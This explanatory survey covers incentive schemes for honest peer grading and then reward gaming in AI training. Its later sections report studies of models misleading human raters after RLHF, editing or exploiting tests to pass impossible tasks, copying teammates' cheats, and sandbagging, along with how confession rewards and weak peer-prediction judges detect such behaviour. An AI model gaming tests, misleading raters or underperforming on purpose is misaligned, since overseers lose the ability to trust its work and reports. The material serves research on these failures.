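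Suppose a match pays 10 points. Careful graders match the teacher 80% of the time and careless ones 50%, and careful reading takes effort worth 1 point. If the teacher checks a share $p$ of the reports, care is worthwhile when

$$8p + (1-p)W - 1 \;\ge\; 5p + (1-p)W.$$

The flat reward cancels, leaving $3p \ge 1$, so the teacher must check at least a third of the reports. In general,

$$p \ge \frac{c}{R\,(m_{\text{careful}} - m_{\text{careless}})},$$

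where $c$ is the effort, $R$ the reward for a match, and the two $m$'s are the matching rates of a careful grader and of the best careless strategy. Classmates' reports don't appear in the formula. Honesty is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, and graders have nothing to gain by coordinating.

Doubling the reward halves the number of checks needed, but a course can give only so much credit for grading. The share of reports the teacher must check also depends on how well a shortcut predicts the teacher's mark. If grading by length matched the teacher's mark 70% of the time, the teacher would have to check every report. At 75%, even checking every report wouldn't make careful reading worthwhile without a larger reward.

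### Why paying for agreement can require more checks

A flat reward for reports that nobody checks seems wasteful, since the teacher could score them against classmates' marks. Suppose the teacher gives 10 points for agreeing with a classmate whenever there is no check. Careful graders agree with each other 80% of the time, and with the teacher equally often. Graders who go by length always agree with each other, but they agree with the teacher half of the time, and with a careful classmate equally often. The table gives each grader's average points, minus effort.

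| Share of reports checked | Everyone is careful | Everyone goes by length | One careful grader, the rest go by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 7 | 8.3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 7 | 5.8 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

When the teacher checks one third of the reports, which was enough with the flat reward, the class still does better by grading on length, and a grader who switches to careful reading alone loses points. The teacher has to check 60% of the reports before the class does as well by grading carefully, and 75% before a lone grader would abandon the shortcut.

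Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that the combined scheme needs at least as many checks as the flat one. The proof assumes that, if reading took no effort and nobody checked, the shortcut would be an equilibrium that rewards graders at least as well as honesty. Under mild assumptions, this holds for every scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge. Their subtitle, *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, slightly overstates the theorem, which allows both schemes to need the same number of checks.

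The result also depends on what the teacher wants. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown require careful honesty to be better for everyone than any other equilibrium. If a teacher only needs honesty to be one equilibrium among several, the example requires no checks, because when classmates grade carefully, a careful grader earns 7 points and a careless one earns 5. Whether that is good enough depends on which equilibrium real students settle into.

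De Alfaro and colleagues found a way to use peer comparisons without this risk. They arrange the students in a tree, compare the top level's grades with the teacher's, and compare each lower level's grades with those of the level above. Students at the top level have a reason to grade carefully, so the students below them can expect to be compared with careful grades. If the incentive at the top is strong enough, honest grading is the only equilibrium. This requires students to know which level they are on and to trust the level above them.

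### Checking the rarer grade more often

When most essays are good, a lazy grader can match the teacher fairly often by always saying "good". Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, reduce the teacher's work by making the chance of a check depend on the grade the grader reports.

In one of their examples, 80% of the essays are good, and the students and the teaching assistant each judge an essay correctly 90% of the time. A student who always says "good" matches the assistant on 74% of the essays, and a student who reads carefully matches on 82%. If a match is worth 25 times the effort of reading an essay, an assistant who checks essays at a fixed rate has to check at least 50% of them to make careful reading worthwhile.

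Their scheme instead checks about 10% of the "good" reports and 29% of the "bad" ones. A report can earn points only if the assistant checks it. A grader who always says "good" now earns about 1.9 points on average, as does one who always says "bad". A careful grader earns 2.9, and the extra point just makes up for the effort of reading, if that effort is counted as 1 point.

With three graders per essay, the assistant has to grade 18% of the essays instead of 50%. With ten graders, it has to grade 23%, because it is more likely that at least one will say "bad". The assistant's workload does not fall when the two grades are equally common.

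When the assistant has graded an essay because one student called it bad, the assistant's mark could also be used to check the other two students at no extra effort, but the scheme sometimes doesn't use it that way. Zarkoob and colleagues proved that a scheme that always checked everyone in this situation would need more grading overall. Their results apply only when there are two possible grades, such as pass and fail.

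### Paying for what a skim can't show

Maine is the American state closest to Africa, but most people guess Florida. Someone who knows this and earns points for agreement has a reason to say "Florida". Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, use this example to introduce a possible way around the problem of cues that take little effort to notice. The expert knows both the right answer and what most other people will say. Similarly, a careful grader can usually tell what a skim of the essay would suggest, but one who only skims can't tell what careful reading would reveal.

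They therefore let graders report their impressions of features that take little effort to check, such as length and writing style, alongside their judgment of quality. A grader's reward depends mainly on what their reports reveal about a classmate's judgment of quality beyond what the classmate's impressions of those features already reveal. One version compares judgments of quality only among essays that gave the same impressions, such as essays that are all free of typos.

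In the worked example, good essays are usually well written, and graders agree about writing much more than about quality. When the score is ordinary mutual information with a careful classmate's grades, a grader who judges only length and writing scores 0.919 nats, and one who also judges quality scores 0.931, about 1% more. When the score counts only the additional information about quality, the figures are 0.0041 and 0.0115, so the grader who also judges quality scores almost three times as much.

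This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the evaluator needs to know which cues take little effort to notice, or to learn this from a large number of essays. Honest reporting is best whatever the others do, but careful reading is worth the effort only if some classmates also read carefully. Graders could also coordinate on a cue that the evaluator hasn't thought of. If they all reported essays with odd submission numbers as "good quality", their reports would share 0.69 nats on the quality part, about 60 times as much as careful graders' reports do.

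The amounts of information are also very small. In the example, judging quality takes the most efficient graders effort worth 5 points. The smallest rewards that make this effort worthwhile are about 424 points per nat of information about quality and about half a point per nat about writing. An error of 0.01 nats in estimating the information about quality would change a grader's reward by about 4 points, nearly as much as the effort is worth.

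### What real participants did

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction scheme. Groups of participants played a game repeatedly in real time. They were willing and able to coordinate on uninformative reports, so these equilibria can occur in practice. Repeated play may have made it easier for them to find a common strategy than it would be for students who grade a few essays a week.

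Other studies have been more encouraging. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* describes an experiment in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, where students earned extra credit for grading quizzes. Students rewarded under a version of the Peer Truth Serum, which gives more credit for agreeing on a rare answer, graded more accurately than those under simpler reward schemes. The experiment didn't establish whether they were more honest or just worked harder. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets, where people trade bets on future events, and found that the two could perform about equally well in online polls.

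Schemes that reward agreement also assume that graders think their own mark is the one a classmate is most likely to give. Without that assumption, honesty is not an equilibrium. A grader who thinks an essay deserves 3 out of 10 but knows that classmates rarely go below 5 does better by reporting 5. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, studied three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX and found that the assumption is likely to fail, especially when there are many possible grades.

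Spot checks have a longer record in the classroom. Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015) describe three years of using the peer review system *Mechanical TA*, including for weekly essays in a class of about 70 students. Teaching assistants evaluated the reviews of students who hadn't yet shown that they could review well, and spot-checked the reviews of the rest. Students could also practise on calibration reviews. The course would have been impossible if assistants had had to grade every essay, and there was evidence that the system helped students learn. A real class can therefore rely on spot checks, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the practice and supervision that came with them.

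Dawson (2015) found that the course staff were satisfied with the system, but many of its users doubted their classmates' ability to grade. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) reports tests of the successor system in four offerings of a large class. This system estimates how well each student grades and uses the estimates to direct the spot checks.

### Do honest graders get the scores they deserve?

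A scheme can reward honesty on average and still treat individual graders unfairly. For example, a grader who deserves a B is treated unfairly if they instead get an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F, even though the average is about a B. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* introduces the term *measurement integrity* for how well a scheme's scores reflect the quality of each person's reports. The researchers simulated classes of 500 students, each of whom graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. They also used more than 10,000 real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

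A simple rule was among the best at identifying good graders. It penalises students by the squared distance between their mark and the average of all four marks for the submission. In simulations with many assignments, its scores were almost perfectly correlated with the graders' true accuracy. Most peer prediction schemes did worse, even when everybody was honest. The researchers left the determinant payment out of their main comparison because it needs at least 22 tasks when there are 11 possible grades. Each student had only four tasks, so without major changes it would have given every student zero.

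The simple rule is also easy to game. Suppose the class average is usually 7 and a student's impression of an essay is 10. An impression that extreme is probably too high, so a report of 8 or 9 will usually be closer to the other marks. In the simulations, moving marks toward the class average reliably raised a student's rank, however many classmates did the same. A single adjusted mark may be a better guess of the essay's quality than an honest one. But if all four graders adjust their marks, the essay's average mark stays too close to 7, and excellent essays get lower marks than they deserve.

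The best compromise combined rewards based on mutual information with a statistical model that estimates how lenient and how reliable each grader is. With the version based on Shannon's measure, none of the simulated strategies meaningfully raised a student's rank on average, though these were basic strategies such as giving every essay a 10 or adding random noise. This version also identified good graders better than most other peer prediction schemes, but not as well as the simple rule. The simulations did not include a low-effort cue that graders could share, so they don't show whether the model would help against the shortcut in the impossibility theorem.

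### Marking down rivals

So far we have assumed that graders care only about the points they earn for grading and the effort of reading. If the course grades essays on a curve, they also have a reason to score their classmates' essays too low.

Spot checks discourage students from marking down classmates to raise their own place in the class, but perhaps not enough. In the example where matching the teacher's grade earns 10 points, a student who calls a good essay bad matches 20% of the time instead of 80%. That loses the student an average of 6 points if the teacher checks the report, or 2 points if the teacher checks only a third of reports. A student who values a higher place at more than 2 points will still mark the essay down.

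Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) explain in *Catch Me if I Can* that if a class ranks essays by their average score, a student who cares only about rank should give everyone else the lowest possible score. They cite a 2016 randomised experiment by Balietti and colleagues, which detected strategic scoring by comparing participants' scores with an honest reference.

Asking graders to rank essays instead of scoring them removes this strategy, because one essay has to come first. To find out what people would do instead, Stelmakh and colleagues had 55 students in a graduate course play a game with 20 positions. Each player had a value from 1 to 20, saw the values of four others and ranked those four players. The final order depended on the places each player received in these rankings. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings, so the game shows how people cheat but doesn't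 measure how often they would do it without being told to.

In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96% were putting their closest competitors last and the most distant players first. A player with a value of 10, for example, would rank players worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 in the order 2, 16, 7, 12. This improves a player's expected place wherever they stand, provided the others are honest. In the fifth round, when the students played against each other instead of honest bots, most kept this strategy, but 16% switched to one designed to beat it.

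Stelmakh and colleagues designed a statistical test to catch such manipulation afterwards. It measures whether graders' rankings help their own work more than chance would explain, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the first four rounds, the test detected the manipulation in 57% to 100% of trials when it had access to the true order, but in only 1% to 17% when it didn't. In the fifth round it rarely detected the manipulation either way, which the researchers attribute to who happened to be ranking whom. Reliable detection therefore seems to need trusted marks, as spot checks do.

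### Rules under which graders can't affect their own rank

Another approach is to remove the reason to cheat by using an *impartial* rule, under which nothing a person reports can change their own result. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) studied such rules in *Sum of Us*, for a group that votes on which of its own members receive a fixed number of prizes. They found that an impartial rule can choose very poor winners if it doesn't use randomness.

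Suppose Ann and Bob vote for each other, and the rule gives the only prize to Ann. If Bob withdraws his vote, he becomes the only person with any votes. But his own vote can't affect whether he wins, so he still loses, and the prize goes to someone with no votes.

Adding prizes doesn't help as long as at least one person has to go without one. Suppose there are $n$ people, and the rule leaves out Dan when nobody votes. Now list every way the other $n-1$ people could each either vote for Dan or abstain.

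- There are $2^{n-1}$ cases, which is an even number. A sensible rule must give Dan a prize in every case except the one in which he has no votes, so he wins in an odd number of cases.
- Whether any other person wins doesn't depend on their own vote. The cases in which they win therefore come in pairs, one with their vote and one without, which makes an even number.
- Adding these up, the total number of prizes over all the cases is odd. But every case awards the same number of prizes and the number of cases is even, so the total has to be even.

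The contradiction means that any impartial rule without randomness will sometimes give prizes only to people with no votes, although somebody else has some.

Randomness makes the problem much less severe. One rule splits the group into two halves at random and counts only votes that cross from one half to the other. If there is one prize, a coin toss decides which half it goes to. The most popular person is in that half with probability one half, and on average half of their votes come from the other side. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular person. Alon and colleagues proved that the same bound holds for any number of prizes. With many prizes and more groups, the loss becomes very small. With a single prize, no impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than half as many votes as the most popular person.

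A teacher could split a class in half, have each half mark the other's essays, and rank the two halves separately. Students' marking then can't affect their own place, but the ranking is less accurate. If ten students compete for two top grades and each half gets one, the two best essays will be in the same half four times out of nine, and one of the students who wrote them won't get a top grade. Stelmakh and colleagues add that impartial rules like this one use marks less efficiently, can reduce reviewers' effort, and are harder to run. For these reasons, many important evaluations, including peer review at conferences, don't use them.

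Impartial rules also don't stop people from making deals. Two students in different halves can both gain by agreeing to praise each other's work. Alon and colleagues proved that no rule that prevents every such deal can do much better than choosing the winners at random.

Under an impartial rule, students can't improve their own place by marking down a rival, but they aren't penalized for trying. In a class divided into halves, a student who gives random marks gets the same place as one who reads every essay carefully. In the terms of the first section, the rule is gaming-proof but not tied to performance. Spot checks can add a penalty. With both the division and spot checks in place, a student in the earlier example who calls a good essay bad loses 2 points on average and no longer improves their own place. A student may still want to help a friend or hurt an enemy in the other half, and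 that average loss of 2 points is the only deterrent.

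## Do human approval and automatic tests make gaming costly?

Most AI systems learn from simpler rewards than those in the schemes for peer graders. People approve or reject a model's answers, or a computer runs the code a model writes and checks the output. No theorem guarantees that gaming either kind of reward lowers the score, so whether it does depends on what the raters can see and what the tests check.

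### Approval rewards what convinces the rater

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process rewards answers that look right to a rater, even if they are wrong.

Say a model answers correctly with probability $a$, and raters approve a share $t$ of its correct answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. The approval rate is then

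$$A = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly ($a$), and raters approve 80% of its correct answers ($t$) and 40% of its wrong ones ($f$). The approval rate is then 60%. Raising accuracy by ten points adds 4 points of approval, while persuading raters to approve ten points more of the wrong answers adds 5. Persuasion also reduces the gain from later improvements in accuracy. Once raters approve 65% of wrong answers, another ten points of accuracy add only 1.5 points of approval.

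Gaming human approval is therefore costly only if raters can tell right answers from wrong ones and if making a wrong answer convincing is harder than getting it right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real raters judge the work of two small models, one trained to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to check the answer against the story. Ten students checked the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

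The reward for answering questions came from a reward model trained either on judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare models. A program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
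|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The students spent slightly more time on the programs after the training than before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result there.

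The results for questions are weaker evidence about RLHF in general than they seem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story. It could assess whether an argument sounded right but could not favor a correct answer over an equally persuasive wrong one. In the formula, $t$ equals $f$ for such a reward model, so accuracy adds no reward. The code also cut the stories given to the language model so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

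Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model that could read the whole story and giving the reward model the story as well. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the study with human raters. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem, because its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

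In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that the uninformed judge is realistic. They say that people with little time can't check a long text either, and that developers with limited computing power often cut their training texts short. Both results fit the formula, because judges reward accuracy when they can check an answer and persuasion when they can't. Wen and colleagues also found that when they trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often. It is still uncertain how often commercial training resembles the uninformed case.

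Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval can reward models for misleading people, and say it has done so in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when preference data bias the reward so that models become more likely to agree with whatever a user believes.

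### Tests reward whatever they check

An eloquent explanation doesn't help a program pass a test, but a test can only catch errors on the inputs it covers. Suppose a careless shortcut gives the wrong output on 1% of possible inputs. Three tests with randomly chosen inputs will all miss the error 97% of the time, and 105 tests will all miss it 35% of the time. MBPP, a common collection of short programming problems, has about three tests per task on average, and its extended version has about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trains the same small models with either set of tests as the reward, keeping everything else identical to isolate the effect of coverage.

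The calculation assumes that the program's author doesn't know which inputs the tests will use. A model that can see the tests can write code that is right on those inputs and wrong on all the others, and adding visible tests of the same kind won't stop it. A model that can edit the tests can pass them without getting even those inputs right. Gaming is costly only if the tests cover everything that matters and the model can neither alter them nor treat the tested cases differently from the rest.

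It is difficult to count how often models game tests because an honest pass usually looks the same as a gamed one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests in programming tasks to contradict the instructions, for example by expecting 3 where the correct answer is 2. Any program that passes must therefore violate the instructions. The researchers told models to follow the written specification and, if a test contradicted it, to stop and explain the problem.

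GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, when one expected value in the tests was wrong. It passed 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the self-contained programming puzzles whose tests had one wrong value.

Small changes to the working conditions greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating. On puzzles with contradictory tests, replacing a loose prompt with the strict one reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the software repairs, letting it end the task by asking for human help reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. This option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from gaming them in other ways. Language models that read the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles and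 42% to 65% on the software repairs.

In these tasks, gaming turns a certain failure into a pass. The results therefore show what a model does when honest work can't succeed, as with the robot that doesn't have time to clean every room, but not whether it would choose gaming over an honest solution within its reach. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy, although they had expected harder tasks to lead to more cheating.

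### Newer models

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave current models similar problems with a faulty test. Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna broke the rule against gaming the test. When told in one added sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they worked in teams without that sentence or any earlier work to look at.

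Agents also copied each other. In teams with a shared record of accepted and rejected work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When another AI model reviewed the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid used released models without further training, so the experiments measure habits the models already had, which can persist even where gaming earns nothing.

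An obviously faulty test can also confuse a model about what its user wants. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks that seem possible to complete honestly, such as locating a photograph from visual clues. The tasks also contain a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing the coordinates. Across nine agents tested in ten categories of work, overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

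Good behaviour in programming didn't carry over to other work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing solution in the software repair tasks, but it cheated in 95% of the mathematical research tasks and scored 72% overall. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder to the prompt often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. CheatBench counts unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, so it measures how willing agents are to cheat, not how much they gain. Phan and colleagues point out that a low score means only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

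METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents involved in a security incident at OpenAI seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

### Keeping the tests secret

If gaming depends on knowing the tests, an evaluator can hide them. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero. It also lowered models' scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks, where the tests usefully guide honest programmers.

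*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader kind of gaming, in which a developer trains a model for the abilities that a public leaderboard tests and neglects everything else. The model really improves at the tested tasks, but the public loses out on the others.

An evaluator might have tests of mathematics and programming but none of Swahili, even though all three matter equally to the public. If it publishes a fixed set of tests, a developer who wants a high score will ignore Swahili. Truong and colleagues proved that any published fixed set that leaves out some tasks can fail in this way. If the evaluator instead keeps its set secret and scores the model on one task drawn from it at random, a developer who thinks all three subjects are equally likely to come up will train for all three, even though the set contains no Swahili task.

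Drawing a task at random from a *published* set would not help. The expected score would equal the average over the set, so the developer would still ignore Swahili. The scheme works only if the developer is unsure what the evaluator can test.

Let $\mu$ be the weights that society gives to the tasks, $\tilde\pi$ the developer's beliefs about which task will come up, and $B$ the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. If $u^*$ is the best achievable value to society and $u$ the value of the model that the developer chooses, Truong and colleagues prove that

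$$u^* - u \;\le\; 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi).$$

TV is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, the same measure used in the total-variation score. Averaged over the developer's beliefs, the socially best model can't do better than the chosen one, or the developer would have chosen it. Changing from the developer's beliefs to society's weights moves a share TV of the probability from some tasks to others. At worst, that share moves from tasks where the socially best model trails the chosen one by $B$ to tasks where it leads by $B$, which raises its average lead by $2B$ times TV. This gives a limit half as large as the published one.

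If the developer puts the chances at 40% for mathematics, 40% for programming and 20% for Swahili, the distance is 0.13 and the published limit is $0.53B$. If the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator can't test Swahili, the distance rises to one third and the limit to $1.33B$. The limit then guarantees nothing, because no loss can exceed $B$. The penalty for neglecting untested tasks therefore depends on the developer's beliefs, and for tasks that the evaluator can't test, it depends on a mistaken belief. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such beliefs are not always measurable or consistent.

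### Leakage against noise

A score from a single task is also very noisy. If the evaluator has $N$ tasks and draws $k$ of them without repeats, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{N-k}{N-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's scores across the tasks. With 90 tasks and a standard deviation of 20 points, a score from one task typically misses the model's true average by 20 points, and a score from ten tasks misses it by about 6.

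Drawing more tasks gives more away, because in this model the evaluator publishes the tasks after each round. Developers learn what it tends to test and begin to specialise. Even for a developer whose beliefs were right at the start, the limit on society's loss after $t$ rounds grows to

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + |F|},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks in existence, after five rounds the limit is about $0.05B$ if the evaluator draws one task at a time, and $0.44B$ if it draws ten. The evaluator has to choose between a noisy ranking and one that developers soon learn to exploit.

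An evaluator can escape some of this conflict by finding out what its tests miss, such as from users' complaints, and shifting its tests toward those gaps. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, and an evaluator who at first knew only tasks that used four of eight skills. If the evaluator never corrected its tests, society's loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks at a time. Corrections made the loss peak and then decline. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is how many real benchmarks operate. Updating is slow. HELM, a well-known set of language-model tests from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

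A model in training is scored far more often than a developer who enters a leaderboard every few months. Because its rewards depend on the hidden tests, it may also learn which behaviour they reward without seeing them.

### A separate reward for admitting to gaming

Developers can also leave the main reward as it is and separately reward the model for reporting when it has gamed that reward. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer.

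This reward model can be fooled too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty should still be the easiest way to score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge into accepting a fake solution, so faking earns more. Afterwards, the model can admit or deny the trick. If the judge would believe a denial half of the time, admitting the trick earns more as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half of the time. The judge should be able to do that easily, because the model can point to exactly what it did, and checking one admitted fault takes less work than searching an answer for every possible one.

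The reward for the answer must be separate from the reward for the confession. Suppose the fake solution has earned 1 point, an accepted confession earns another, and the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials. Admitting the trick then earns 0.9 points on average for the confession, while denying it earns 0.5, so the model does better by being honest. If admitting the trick also lost the model the point for its answer, it would average 0.9 points in total for admitting it and 1.5 for denying it.

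In evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed when it did. If it had broken its instructions in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations.

A more direct test of the theory used a deliberately weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to satisfy the judge without meeting the word counts, so the judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. As Barak and colleagues had predicted, the same judge was easy to game when it scored the answers but not when it scored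 the confessions. Word counts are a favourable case, though, because even a poor counter can check a single sentence once the model has pointed it out.

Barak and colleagues report that training made confessions more complete in most follow-up evaluations, but not in one on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In that evaluation, the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the consequences of a high score. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly to what its developers ask about but leave out problems they didn't think to ask about.

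Confessions add no penalty for gaming the main task, since the model keeps whatever it gained. OpenAI presents them as a way to detect misbehaviour, not to prevent it. They can penalize lying about it, provided the judge accepts true admissions more often than it accepts false denials or omissions.

Subtle violations may not meet this condition. Suppose the judge notices a particular omission only 1% of the time, but misunderstands and rejects a truthful admission of it 5% of the time. Not mentioning the omission earns 0.99 points on average, and admitting it earns 0.95. Deducting more than 4 points for every omission the judge discovers would give honesty the higher average score, but no penalty can do so for violations the judge never discovers.

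## Can agreement between models train honesty into a model stronger than its overseer?

When a model knows more than anyone who could mark its answers, a developer can't count on a judge to notice a convincing falsehood. With peer prediction, the developer could ask several models the same question and reward each one for how much its answer helps predict the others' answers, which doesn't require a judge who knows the correct answer. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen do this with a predictor far smaller than the models it scores.

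### How a small model scores larger ones

Each round involves three models. The *source* is the model being scored, the *target* is another model that answered the same question, and the *expert* is a separate model that tries to predict the target's answer. The expert first reads three other questions with both models' answers, to learn how each tends to respond. It then gives a probability to the target's exact answer $A_t$, once without seeing the source's answer $A_s$ and once after seeing it. The source's score uses the same formula as GEM:

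$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

Every model takes a turn as the source for every other model, and the scores add up over all the experts.

The expert might at first give the target's answer a 1 in 100 chance. An honest source that raises this to 1 in 5 would then score 3.0 nats, and a source whose false answer lowers it to 1 in 500 would score −1.6 nats. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right.

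### What the theorems require

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on how likely every combination of answers is. A model counts as honest if it gives the answer it believes, even if that answer is wrong. Honesty gives a source its highest expected score if the other participants are honest and the experts report their true probabilities, as in the scheme of Miller and colleagues. The data processing inequality implies that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score.

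Models with different training data won't share a prior. The second theorem therefore lets every participant and expert have its own, drawn at random from a common population. A large and varied group of experts leaves little to gain from a lie aimed at one expert's quirks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying alone, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

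$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, $I_0$ limits how strongly one model's answer can bear on another's, and $L_0$ limits how far two priors can disagree.

If a question has four options and everyone always gives each option at least a 1% chance, then $I_0$ and $L_0$ are each at most about 4.6. To guarantee that the gain from lying is below 0.1 nats with 95% probability, the theorem then requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. If the answer could be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, the same calculation would give more than seven million of each. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, too few for the theorem to support its results.

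### Undoing training in deception

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy using the scores. The participants were four copies of the ordinary model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of their size. The researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each. The questions came from a set of 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

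The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. It recovered less when the rewards came from a model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

A very weak model can therefore pick out honest answers well enough to be useful. But three of the four participants were honest. The researchers also collected and scored the answers before this training began, so the model couldn't learn by trial and error which answers fooled the expert, as models can in the reinforcement learning that Gao and colleagues studied. The same training made little difference to a Llama model that hadn't been trained to deceive, which suggests that the training mostly restores knowledge a model already has.

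### Why a stronger expert can do worse

The researchers also tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones without training any model on them. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies on the source more than a strong one does because it can't work out the answer itself, so a false answer makes its prediction much worse. They found a similar trend with the question-answering model from the previous section, which had learned through RLHF to mislead people.

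Telling honest answers from deceptive ones is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

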